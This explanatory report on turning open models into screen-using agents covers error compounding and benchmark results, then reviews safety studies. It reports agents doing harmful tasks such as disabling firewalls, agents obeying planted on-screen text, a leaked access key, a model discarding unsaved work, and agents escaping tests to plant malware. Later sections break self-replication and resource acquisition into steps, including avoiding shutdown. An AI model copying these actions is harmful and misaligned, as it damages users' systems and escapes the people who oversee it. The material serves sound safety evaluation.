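#### No checking or repair

In OS-Omni's imitation bank, an agent submitted the same transfer twice. In the travel application, an agent made five confirmed bookings but duplicated one and left out another. The total was right, so the agent needed to compare each booking with the request to find the mistake.

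These errors would be expensive outside a test. Resetting a virtual machine undoes a duplicate transfer, but a real bank customer would have to get the money back. A harness could require the agent to check recent transactions before it repeats any payment, order or message.

Agents rarely make such checks. XLANG Lab found that recovery and repair together took up less than 7% of each model's activity. This is a problem because most of the models' attempts ended with errors.

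### How small errors add up

If errors are independent and any error ruins the task, an agent that gets each step right with probability $p$ finishes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. At 98% per step, the chance for 30 steps, about the average on OSWorld, is

$$0.98^{30} \approx 0.55$$

Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 318 steps on OSWorld 2.0. For a task of that length, the chance is

$$0.98^{318} \approx 0.002$$

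or 0.2%. To finish half of the 318-step tasks, the agent would need a success rate per step of

$$0.5^{1/318} \approx 0.998$$

So it would have to make about one error in 460 steps, where it now makes one in 50.

Recovery changes this calculation because an error that the agent repairs doesn't ruin the task. If the agent notices and repairs a share $r$ of its errors, the chance of finishing is

$$\bigl(1-(1-p)(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

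At 98% per step, this gives:

| Share of errors repaired | 30 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 74% | 4% |
| 75% | 86% | 20% |
| 90% | 94% | 53% |

Repairing 90% of errors therefore helps as much as making 90% fewer. For long tasks, training an agent to notice and fix its mistakes may be easier than training it to get nearly every click right. UI-TARS and EvoCUA both include such training.

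The formula leaves out the extra steps that repairs take, which can use up the step budget. It also treats every error as repairable, but an agent can't unsend an email. If a tenth of the errors can't be undone, the agent can repair at most 90% of errors and can't do better than 53% on the long tasks.

The real results fit this model only partly. MiniMax M3 completed 8% of the workflows that take people under 45 minutes and 9.5% of those that take 45 to 90 minutes, so its success rate didn't fall at first. It also scored zero on 45% of all workflows, whereas an agent that worked well and slipped near the end would usually have earned partial credit.

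A single obstacle can matter as much as the length of a task. XLANG Lab classed 44% of the tasks that take people less than half an hour as hard for the agents, and only 11% as easy. Even in a short task, an agent can get stuck on a moving pop-up that a person would close without thinking. If an agent always fails at the same kind of obstacle, improving its average step would do little to help.

### Why scores drop between tests

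#### Longer tasks

Task length probably explains much of the drop on OSWorld 2.0, where Claude Opus 4.7 needed about ten times as many steps as agents typically take on OSWorld. It can't explain the drop on OpenComputer, where Kimi K2.6 averaged 36 steps and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 32, close to OSWorld's 30. EvoCUA-8B and GUI-Owl-1.5-8B averaged 67 and 74 steps on OpenComputer, but other models finished many of the same tasks in half as many, so the extra steps probably result from the two models' difficulty with the tasks.

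#### Unfamiliar software

OS-Omni provides the best evidence that familiarity with a platform matters. It adjusted its tasks so that people would need similar numbers of steps on every platform, and people did about equally well on all of them. But GLM-5.3 completed 68.8% of the Linux tasks and 6.3% of the Windows tasks. Much of the public work on computer-use agents uses Ubuntu, so a model may well have seen far more of Ubuntu than of Windows in training. The platforms also have different controls and prompts, which could explain part of the gap.

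#### A different harness

Qwen's results suggest that the harness matters a great deal. With only the mouse and keyboard, Qwen3.8-Max had a partial score of 46.9 in the OpenGCUA team's Ubuntu tests, compared with 28.0 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On OS-Omni's Linux tasks, Qwen3.8-Max completed 6.3% and DeepSeek completed 62.5%. Differences in tasks and scoring are unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

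Qwen 3.8 27B completed none of the 48 Linux tasks, although Tencent measured 52.5% on OSWorld-Verified for the earlier Qwen3.6-27B. One possible cause is a mismatch in coordinates. OS-Omni's desktop prompts require Python code with positions taken from the screenshot, while the Qwen team trained Qwen3-VL on a scale from 0 to 1000. The 27B model did best on iOS, where the prompt suggests fractions of the screen, which would fit this explanation. But it completed only three tasks there, and Qwen 3.8 Max did best on Android, where the prompt specifies pixels. A builder who gets a score near zero should check where the clicks landed before concluding that the model can't do the tasks.

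OS-Omni's harness also gives the model only the current screenshot and the three latest steps, whereas UI-TARS keeps all of its earlier thoughts. A model that reads an account number at step 5 may no longer have it at step 10 unless it keeps repeating the number. Claude Opus 5.5 still matched people on the workflows that join a desktop and a phone, so a model can do well despite this limit, but the limit may make weaker models seem more forgetful than they would with a longer history.

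#### Overfitting

An agent overfits when training improves its performance on one test without improving its general ability. Wei and colleagues conclude that EvoCUA-8B and GUI-Owl-1.5-8B generalise poorly, based on how far their scores fell. They may be right, but specialised training can't be the only cause, because the score of the general model Qwen3.5-9B fell almost as steeply, from 41.8% to 7.8%. EvoCUA-8B also stayed 3.1 points ahead of Qwen3.5-9B on OpenComputer, a lead that is unlikely to be chance with 1,000 tasks.

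The case for overfitting is stronger for GUI-Owl-1.5-8B. It led Qwen3.5-9B by 10.5 points on OSWorld-Verified but trailed it by 2.1 on OpenComputer. A harness poorly suited to GUI-Owl could also explain this reversal, and Wei and colleagues did not run a controlled comparison to separate the two explanations.

OpenComputer's results therefore most likely come from a combination of unfamiliar programs, stricter checks and a different harness, with some overfitting in at least one agent. A builder can find out how much each contributes by running the base model and the finished agent in the same harness on both tests. Wei and colleagues' results don't include EvoCUA-8B's base model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, so they can't be used to make this comparison for that agent.

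Splitting the results by program would also help explain the failures. If training improves the agent's results in LibreOffice but not in MuseScore, the agent probably needs practice with more programs. If the gain disappears even in LibreOffice, the builder should first check that the harness reads the agent's actions correctly. If it does, the agent may have learned OSWorld's particular tasks.

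## Check whether refusals and caution survive the conversion

A model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may still carry it out as an agent. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that most safety tests cover chatbots or agents with a few simplified tools. A converted model operates real software, and its further training mostly rewards finishing tasks and contains few examples of refusing. The Qwen release reports give no refusal rates, so a builder has to measure them before and after the conversion.

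### Misuse, hostile text and accidents

A "safe" agent can mean one that refuses a user's harmful requests, ignores hostile instructions planted on the screen (prompt injection), or avoids accidental damage during ordinary work. These are different abilities, so an agent that refuses to write a fraudulent letter may still obey a fake system message on a web page.

OS-Harm, a 2025 test by Kuntz and colleagues in OSWorld-style environments, has a category for each of the three and uses a language model to judge the attempts. *OSGuard* (2026) covers only accidents, where neither the user nor the on-screen content is malicious.

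Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorGuard*, tested agents on OS-Harm and RiOSWorld. They report that ByteDance's UI-TARS behaved unsafely in 66.5% of cases. That headline figure doesn't separate misuse from the other two problems, and there is no matching figure for the base model, so it can't show what the conversion changed.

### Answers in words and answers in coordinates

Even before conversion, some vision-language models refuse harmful requests less often when they must answer with a location instead of words. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) gave five models 15,401 harmful requests about images, each in two forms, one asking for an answer in words and the other for a point or box on the image. On requests involving direct harm, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 78.0% of the time when asked for words but only 9.7% of the time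 when asked for a location. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 93.6% and 74.1%.

The language model that judged the answers counted empty answers and boxes around irrelevant things as refusals, so some of the 9.7% may be failures to find the target. The test used single images rather than live computers. But an agent turns locations into clicks, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to its behaviour.

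Shayegani and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches models to refuse in words, and that this doesn't carry over to the coordinates that grounding training teaches. Their training experiments support this. Adding refusals only in words lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate for location requests from 9.7% to 1.8%. A mixture that included refusals of location requests raised it to 96.5% and hardly changed the model's pointing accuracy. The model also refused more harmless requests, with refusals on one separate test rising from 15.3% to 24.7%.

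In one version, the model refuses by returning a tiny placeholder box in the corner of the image. A builder who uses this version has to make the harness recognise the box as a refusal, or the harness may click there.

Giving a model tools can also weaken its refusals. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that tools raised the share of harmful requests that models failed to refuse by 5.7 percentage points on average. The increase appeared in every model and on every data set in the main experiment.

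### Harmful requests on a working computer

Tian and colleagues' test, CUAHarm, has 52 harmful computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall or leaking confidential data, and 52 harmful requests of the kind people send to chatbots. A program checks the final state of an isolated machine to see whether the agent caused the harm. A failed task counts as a refusal only if it failed because the agent explicitly declined.

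Among the models with public weights, Mistral Large 2 completed 81% of the harmful computer tasks through a command line, and Llama 3.3 70B completed 65%. UI-TARS-1.5 completed 42% through the screen, compared with an average of 28% for the general models that used the screen. Tian and colleagues report that UI-TARS-1.5 refused few tasks and attribute its higher completion rate to more reliable actions. When told to disable the firewall, it opened the right tool directly, while most of the other models opened unrelated programs and got stuck.

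The same study compared chatbots with agents on the 52 chatbot-style requests. Llama 3.3 70B complied successfully with 10% as a chatbot and 44% as an agent. Other differences between the two setups could explain part of this gap. The chatbots ran on public services such as Meta's, which may add safeguards of their own, and the agent had instructions not to give up easily. A builder should check the harness for similar instructions, because wording meant to discourage laziness may also discourage refusals.

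### When failure looks like caution

An agent can fail at harmful tasks because it lacks the skill to finish them, so a low completion rate doesn't show that it is safe. In CUAHarm, GPT-4o completed none of the harmful computer tasks through the screen, but it refused only 11.5% of them. With a command line, it completed 57.7%.

One way to separate inability from caution is to give the agent a harmless twin of each harmful task, with the same steps but no harmful purpose. Let $h$ be the share of harmful tasks it completes and $b$ the share of harmless twins. If the twins are equally difficult, the share of otherwise achievable harm that caution prevented is

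$$1 - \frac{h}{b}$$

Tian and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on such twins, and it completed 59.6% of the harmful tasks and 82.7% of the harmless ones. The formula gives 28%, close to the 30.8% of harmful tasks that the model explicitly refused.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model completes 5% of both kinds of task and the agent trained from it completes 45% of both. Caution is zero for both models, so the conversion removed no refusals, but it made the model nine times as likely to complete a harmful task.

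The formula works poorly for very weak models, because 5% of 52 tasks is only two or three successes. For those models, a builder can count explicit refusals or look at what the model attempted.

*RiOSWorld* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) took the latter approach with 492 risky tasks on a live Ubuntu desktop. In about half, the user makes a risky request. In the rest, the agent encounters a hazard such as a fake website. GPT-4o read each agent's thoughts and actions and judged whether the agent was heading towards the harm (the "intention" rate), while fixed rules checked whether the harm occurred (the "completion" rate). Across ten models, the intention rate averaged 84.9% and the completion rate averaged 59.6%.

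Three of the ten were open base models that nobody had converted. The table gives intention, then completion, for some of the categories:

| Risk, % of attempts | Qwen2-VL-72B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Llama 3.2 90B Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful image, audio or video work | 100 → 18.4 | 100 → 10.2 | 30.0 → 28.0 |
| Harmful office documents | 90.5 → 81.0 | 4.5 → 4.5 | 95.5 → 66.7 |
| Dangerous system operations | 93.3 → 83.3 | 90.0 → 86.7 | 90.0 → 83.3 |
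| Fake websites | 100 → 77.8 | 100 → 76.5 | 100 → 73.2 |
| Misleading text on the screen | 66.7 → 75.0 | 53.1 → 68.8 | 100 → 100 |

Qwen2.5-VL-72B went along with every harmful media request but completed only about a tenth of them. Better screen skills could raise that share even if the model became no more willing. It went along with only one of 22 requests involving harmful office documents, so it showed some caution there that a conversion could remove.

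Misleading text led the two Qwen models to cause harm more often than they appeared to be attempting it. Yang and colleagues describe a similar problem with pop-ups, where agents aim for the close button, miss, and click the pop-up itself. Better grounding should prevent some of these accidents, so a conversion can make an agent safer in this respect while making it more dangerous in another.

These rates aren't estimates of how often agents cause harm in everyday use. Yang and colleagues favoured tasks that often triggered the risk, and they made some risks easier to trigger because the agents were weak.

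### One base model before and after training

Direct comparisons of a base model with the agent trained from it are rare. In the clearest one, *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on different mixtures of examples. They tested the resulting agents on OSWorld and on OS-BLIND, where the user's instruction looks harmless but carrying it out in that situation causes harm.

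| Training added to Qwen3.5-9B | OSWorld, % | OS-BLIND, harm avoided, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 5.0 |
| Ordinary tasks | 49.0 | 6.7 |
| Ordinary tasks and avoidable hazards | 53.2 | 13.0 |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5 | 67.7 |
| Ordinary tasks and a larger set of refusals | 43.2 | 66.7 |
| Ordinary tasks, hazards and refusals | 49.7 | 66.3 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 54.2 | 64.3 |

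Training on ordinary tasks alone made the agent more capable and barely changed how often it avoided harm. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 300 tasks, and at that size a rise of 1.7 points could easily be chance. But the base model avoided harm only 5% of the time, so training could not have lowered that rate much.

The big difference came from refusal examples, although they made up only 81 of the 2,740 recordings in the full mixture. They cover openly harmful instructions and tasks that can't be finished safely. The hazard examples show an agent avoiding a trap, such as a fake login page, and still completing the user's task. Replacing the hazard examples with more refusals lowered the OSWorld score by 6.5 points and didn't improve avoidance, so a builder should include both kinds.

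Kang and colleagues warn that OS-BLIND can't distinguish a refusal from a safe completion or an ordinary failure. General inability probably doesn't explain the jump to 66.3%, because the agent's OSWorld score also rose. But the agent may have stopped in many cases where a safe route existed.

In a rougher comparison from their results, Qwen3-VL-8B avoided harm in 10.7% of OS-BLIND tasks, and EvoCUA-8B, which started from that model's Thinking variant, avoided it in 6.0%. If the test has 300 tasks, the gap is about twice its standard deviation, so it is probably not due to chance. Training may have weakened the model's caution, or a more capable agent may have finished more of the harmful tasks.

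Other converted agents also scored low. The agent from *ComputerRL* avoided harm in 14.0% of tasks, UI-TARS-1.5-7B in 5.0% and the three OpenCUA models in 1.0% to 2.3%. Closed models did poorly too, at 27.0% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 5.0% for Qwen3.7-Plus.

None of these results shows how conversion affects refusals of openly harmful requests. RiOSWorld covers such requests but tested only unconverted open models, and CUAHarm tested UI-TARS-1.5 but not its base model. A builder can measure this effect by running the base and converted models in the same harness, on the same harmful tasks and a harmless version of each.

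### Accidental damage during ordinary work

OSWorld 2.0 adds side-effect checks to some of its long office workflows. They test for leaked passwords or keys, a full disk, damaged documents, unsafe background processes and weakened security settings. The checks are separate from the task score, so an agent can get full marks and still fail one.

In one such case, an agent had to finish a machine-learning project and upload its code. It opened a file containing a secret access key at step 56, treated the key as part of the working program, and later uploaded the file. XLANG Lab gave the run full marks for the visible task, but the side-effect check detected the leak. In another case, an agent saw that only about 398 MB of disk space remained, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, and filled the disk.

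Neither example is known to involve an open model. The leaked key came from a run of Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet 4.6, and XLANG Lab doesn't name the model in its account of the full disk.

XLANG Lab also counted risky shortcuts by two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, across 216 attempts. The models bypassed the visible interface in about a third of attempts and extracted hidden application data in about 14%. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 repeatedly forced LibreOffice to close and then discarded the recovery data, which on a real computer could have destroyed a user's unsaved work. The counts don't cover open agents, so a builder would have to run the same checks on the converted model.

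Some harm becomes apparent only when an agent combines information from several screens. For example, one screen might mark a file as confidential, and a later one might show that the destination folder is public. *SEAM* (2026) tested 11 models on 3,000 cases of this general kind. Models often carried out harms that they refused when the harm was stated openly. Their main weakness was failing to act on the danger, which they often recognised before continuing. Matched harmless cases helped show that the closed models that avoided the harm did so largely by doing less.

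### Safeguards around the model

In a composite agent, the planner has to do most of the refusing, because an instruction such as "click the Send button" gives the grounding model no sign of whether the message is harmful. *PhoneHarness* (2026) reports refusal rates of 80.0% to 90.0% for dangerous actions across four pairings of planner and screen model, and concludes that both models matter. However, the percentages are consistent with a test of only 30 tasks, which would mean that the best and worst pairings differ by three tasks. A builder who changes either model should repeat the refusal test, but these results are too close to justify choosing one pairing over another.

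A harness can also include a separate safety model. Zhang and colleagues trained one that reads the agent's thought before each action and rewrites the thought if the plan looks unsafe, so the agent can continue more safely. It lowered UI-TARS's unsafe rate from 66.5% to 13.0%. The safety model protects users who choose to use it, but anyone who downloads the agent's weights can run the agent without it.

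## Judge whether the agent could obtain resources and sustain itself

The developer can't switch off a downloaded agent, but the agent still needs a computer that somebody has to pay for. A self-sufficient agent would cover those costs itself and keep running without human help. To do this, a converted model would need several separate abilities, only some of which involve using a screen.

| Part | Is using a screen the obstacle? | Is a command line enough? | What public weights change |
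|---|---|---|---|
| Earning money | Partly, since much office work happens in graphical programs | For programming and data work | No provider can cut off the model |
| Holding accounts and paying | At sign-up, but identity checks are the bigger hurdle | Once an account exists and accepts commands | Nothing |
| Renting computers | At sign-up | After sign-up | The agent needs more computing power, because it has to run the model itself |
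| Having a copy of the model | No | Yes | The copy is already available |
| Installing and running it | No | Yes | The copy can run without the developer's servers |
| Staying in operation | Rarely | For maintenance, but not for dealing with people | The developer can't stop it, though the computer's owner can |

Converting a model into a screen agent should therefore help most with earning money and opening accounts. It helps little with copying or installing the model.

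### Copying and starting the model

The best-known claims about open models come from Fudan University. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B a command line and told each to replicate itself on the local device. Qwen2.5-72B is the text-only counterpart of the model behind OpenCUA-72B. They counted an attempt as successful if a second copy of the model and its agent software was running independently of the first.

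Qwen succeeded in nine of ten attempts and Llama in five, and neither refused. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence intervals are wide (roughly 55% to 100% for Qwen and 19% to 81% for Llama), so the results don't show which model is better at this. Some failures were basic. In three attempts Llama had no workable plan, and at times it started a dummy server in place of a model. One agent suspected a conflict between programs and shut down the server that its own model was running on.

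The follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), covered 32 models with downloadable weights. Each agent had to gain access to a second isolated environment, transfer its files there, start the model and then start the agent program. Eleven of the 32 managed this at least once in ten attempts. Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-32B succeeded seven times, and Qwen2.5-14B, which fits on a good personal computer, succeeded three times. Some of the other 21 may also be capable of it, since an agent with a 26% chance of success per attempt would fail all ten attempts about 5% of the time.

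"No human intervention" applies only to what happened after the run started. The prompt contained the login details for the second environment, and the project folder already held the weights and the scripts for launching them. The researchers left some required packages off the installation list, so the agents had to work out part of the setup themselves. But no agent had to earn money, prove an identity or stay unnoticed. Ordinary computer viruses have also copied themselves for decades, and nobody takes that as evidence that they can sustain themselves.

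OpenAI and Google had earlier reported that their models could complete only a few of the steps in replication. Pan and colleagues blame those results on test software that didn't bring out the models' full ability. That may be part of the explanation, but the first step also differed. By their own comparison, OpenAI's tests involved a Bitcoin wallet and Google DeepMind's involved a real cloud service, while the Fudan agents logged in to an imitation service on a local network. The Fudan results are good evidence that open models from 2024 could install and start software they had been given, including their own, but provide very little evidence about the other parts of replication.

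The first paper's report of an agent avoiding shutdown also needs careful interpretation, because Pan and colleagues had added code instructing the agent to replicate when a shutdown signal arrived.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested whether agents copy themselves under the ordinary pressures of running a service. Qwen2.5-72B did so in every attempt, as did Qwen3-32B when it answered without reasoning first. A related test in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) measured separately whether a model tries to copy itself and whether it succeeds. Llama-3.1-8B tried every time and never succeeded, while DeepSeek-V3 succeeded every time. These tests measure what an agent does with machines it already has, so a 100% rate is not evidence that it could obtain machines itself.

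### RepliBench and the steps before and after copying

RepliBench, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers more of the sequence. Its 20 evaluations test obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, replicating onto the new machines and persisting there. Tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, follows 11 of the evaluations over time.

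The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on these 11 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60%. The leading models did best at obtaining computing power and money but struggled to replicate onto the machines and keep access to them.

This order is surprising because much weaker models had copied themselves at Fudan. The most likely explanation is that the Fudan agents already had suitable hardware and launch scripts. The order also makes it unsafe to assume that the technical steps are solved and the financial steps are the hard ones.

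Still, the tasks are simplified versions of the real actions, and a real agent would have to complete several in a row without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages would pass all four 13% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute judged in 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The Agent Matrix results don't necessarily contradict the finding about spontaneous replication, because those agents had a service to maintain and an extra copy could help them do it.

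AISI doesn't name the two models that passed 60% on RepliBench, and its results combine open and closed models. The institute put open models four to eight months behind closed ones in general ability. If the same lag holds for RepliBench, an open model would have reached 60% by about spring 2026. It could have taken longer, because the eight-month figure comes from long tasks, where open models may do worse. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

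Over time, agents may rely less on the screen to make payments. The UK AI Security Institute classified more than 1,000 public connectors that link AI systems to financial tools. Among those published between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share could carry out transactions as well as read data. The institute relied on the publishers' descriptions and didn't check that the connectors worked. An agent would still need an account to connect.

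Another test, *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), requires a copy to keep working across different computing environments. It found significant obstacles to lasting replication in both open and closed models, including trouble retaining context. Open agents have the same problem in long office tasks, where they often lose track of the goal.

### Open models on test networks in 2026

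Newer open models have gone further than the Fudan agents. Palisade Research reported in May 2026 that Qwen3.5-122B-A10B copied itself to another machine in 6% to 19% of attempts, and Qwen3.6-27B did so in 33%. In the same tests, the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts to copy Qwen's weights. The researchers had planted security flaws in the target machines (Euronews, 2026), so these rates don't apply to well-maintained computers.

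In October, Anthropic published experiments on whether models could spread across poorly secured household devices. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 completed it in tests that Anthropic had simplified by removing some security steps. It was the only open-weight model to do so, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*.

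The small models that Anthropic tested, including Qwen3.5-9B, had trouble finishing tasks. Fara1.5-9B and SCALECUA-9B are built on Qwen3.5-9B, and their training taught them to finish longer tasks and recover from errors. That training took place on screens and may not transfer to a command line, so only a test of the converted agents would show whether it helps.

Anthropic expects that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the work interesting but sees "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Anthropic has some commercial interest in the warning because it sells closed models that compete with open ones. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University considers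 the scenario reasonable to study but says that nobody yet knows how likely it is. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts likewise think it is too soon to panic about Palisade's work.

Model size is one reason for doubt. The weight file in Palisade's experiment was about 119 GB, according to Live Science, and the receiving machine must also be able to run the model. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) argues that copying weights takes few resources and is exact, but that the computing a large model needs would make its covert spread easy to detect. He adds that better hardware and algorithms could change this. Training a successor instead of copying itself would take a model billions of tokens and days of processor time, and Hintze considers this infeasible for large models at present.

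### What a completed task costs

An agent that stays within the law has to earn the money to keep running. The workflows in OSWorld 2.0 resemble paid work. Using a wage-based measure, XLANG Lab attributes 23.8% of their economic value to preparing documents, 17.8% to software and databases, and 16.3% to finance and operations analysis. The lab also reports the average cost of an attempt, which gives a cost per completed workflow. The last column divides that cost by the median human time of 1.6 hours to show the hourly pay at which a person would cost the same.

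| Model | Cost per attempt | Completed, % | Cost per completed workflow | Equivalent hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | $2.4 | 4.6 | $52 | $33 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $6.6 | 4.6 | $143 | $90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, several actions per step | $33.6 | 18.2 | $185 | $115 |
| GPT-5.5 | $25.5 | 13.0 | $196 | $123 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, several actions per step | $72.4 | 20.6 | $351 | $220 |

MiniMax M3 completes less than a quarter as many workflows as Claude Opus 4.8, but each workflow it completes costs about a seventh as much. At $33 an hour, it looks competitive with many office workers.

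That figure is too favourable. MiniMax M3 completed only five of the 108 workflows, so its true completion rate could plausibly be from 1.5% to 10.5%, and the cost per completed workflow from about $23 to $160. Completion rates also fall as workflows get longer, so the five it completed probably replaced less human work than the median suggests. If they would have taken a person an hour on average, the equivalent pay rises to $52 an hour. Paying $52 for 22 attempts also doesn't guarantee that a particular job gets done, because the model may fail at it every time.

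The largest omission is the cost of finding out which attempts succeeded. XLANG Lab has a program for each task that knows the right final state, but a customer with a new task has no such program. If $a$ is the cost of an attempt, $v$ the cost of checking it and $p$ the chance of success, then

$$\text{cost per completed task} = \frac{a+v}{p}$$

If a person earning $30 an hour needs ten minutes to check each result, each check costs $5, and MiniMax M3's cost per completed workflow is $(2.4+5)/0.046$, or about $161. The same person could have done the median task for $48.

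Automatic checking is cheaper but works badly when successes are rare. The checks used for Fara-7B matched human judgments 83.3% of the time. If a checker were that accurate on both good and bad results, it would correctly accept 3.8% of MiniMax M3's attempts and wrongly accept 15.9%, so about four out of five accepted results would be faulty. An agent that delivered them would soon lose its customers. A mistake can also cost far more than the attempt, as with the agent that sent the same bank transfer twice.

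A better harness changes this calculation a great deal. When it could use code as well as the mouse, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 26.8% of the 82 offline OSWorld 2.0 tasks in the OpenGCUA team's tests, the best open-weight result there. Assuming an attempt also cost $2.40, a completed task would cost $9 without checking and $28 with ten minutes of checking, both well below $48. The gain came mostly from shell commands, so programming may matter more than using a screen for much office work. XLANG Lab points out that only 34% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam, another test of economically valuable work, name graphical software as the main tool.

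### From completed tasks to an income

An agent small enough to run on one A100 would need to earn only about $36 a day to rent it at Spheron's price. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, the median OSWorld 2.0 task would pay $48, so three completed tasks every four days would cover the rent. At MiniMax M3's completion rate, completing that many would take about 16 attempts a day.

The OSWorld 2.0 test gives the agent a task, the files and working accounts. An agent running a business would have to find customers, agree on a price, deliver the work, collect the money and deal with complaints. It would also have to do this for months, while even the longest OSWorld 2.0 workflows take a person hours. An open model that finishes fewer than one in 20 of these workflows is very unlikely to do better at running a business.

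Someone who wanted a persistent agent could remove much of the difficulty by opening the accounts, renting the first machine and finding the customers, leaving the agent to do the work and pay the bills. Such an agent wouldn't be self-sufficient, but it could run for long periods with little human attention.

### Nearly in place, or still far off

There is a reasonable case that open agents are close to being able to obtain resources and sustain themselves. Their weights are public, open models could install and start themselves in 2024, and one completed Anthropic's simplified replication test in 2026. The leading models passed most of RepliBench's selected tasks in 2025, and open models tend to catch up within months. What they still lack is mostly persistence, which training on long tasks could improve quickly.

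The reason to doubt that these agents could sustain themselves is their unreliability, since an agent that must cover its own costs has to succeed repeatedly. All of these successes took place in environments that researchers had prepared, often with the hardest steps removed or simplified. In realistic work lasting an hour or two, the open models without code tools failed more than 95% of the time.

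Which of the two matters more depends on the consequences of failure. An agent that works for customers loses income and trust with every mistake, so low reliability probably keeps honest self-sufficiency some way off. An agent that spreads to other people's machines could tolerate many failures if nobody noticed them. At a success rate of one in three, three attempts per copy would keep the number of copies steady. However, that rate comes from deliberately flawed machines, and people who noticed failures would shut the copies down. Low reliability is therefore less of a barrier to misuse than to lawful earning, and ordinary computer security matters more for preventing misuse.

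AI agents have already taken unauthorised actions outside their intended test environments. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes one agent that faked identities to plant malware and another that broke into a real website. The reported cases involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic, not agents converted from open models. Laboratories and government testers record what their agents do and sometimes publish it, but a private owner of a converted agent may not notice or report such an action. A builder can make these actions easier to notice by keeping complete logs and by testing each part of self-sufficiency separately, with imitation accounts and play money on an isolated network.
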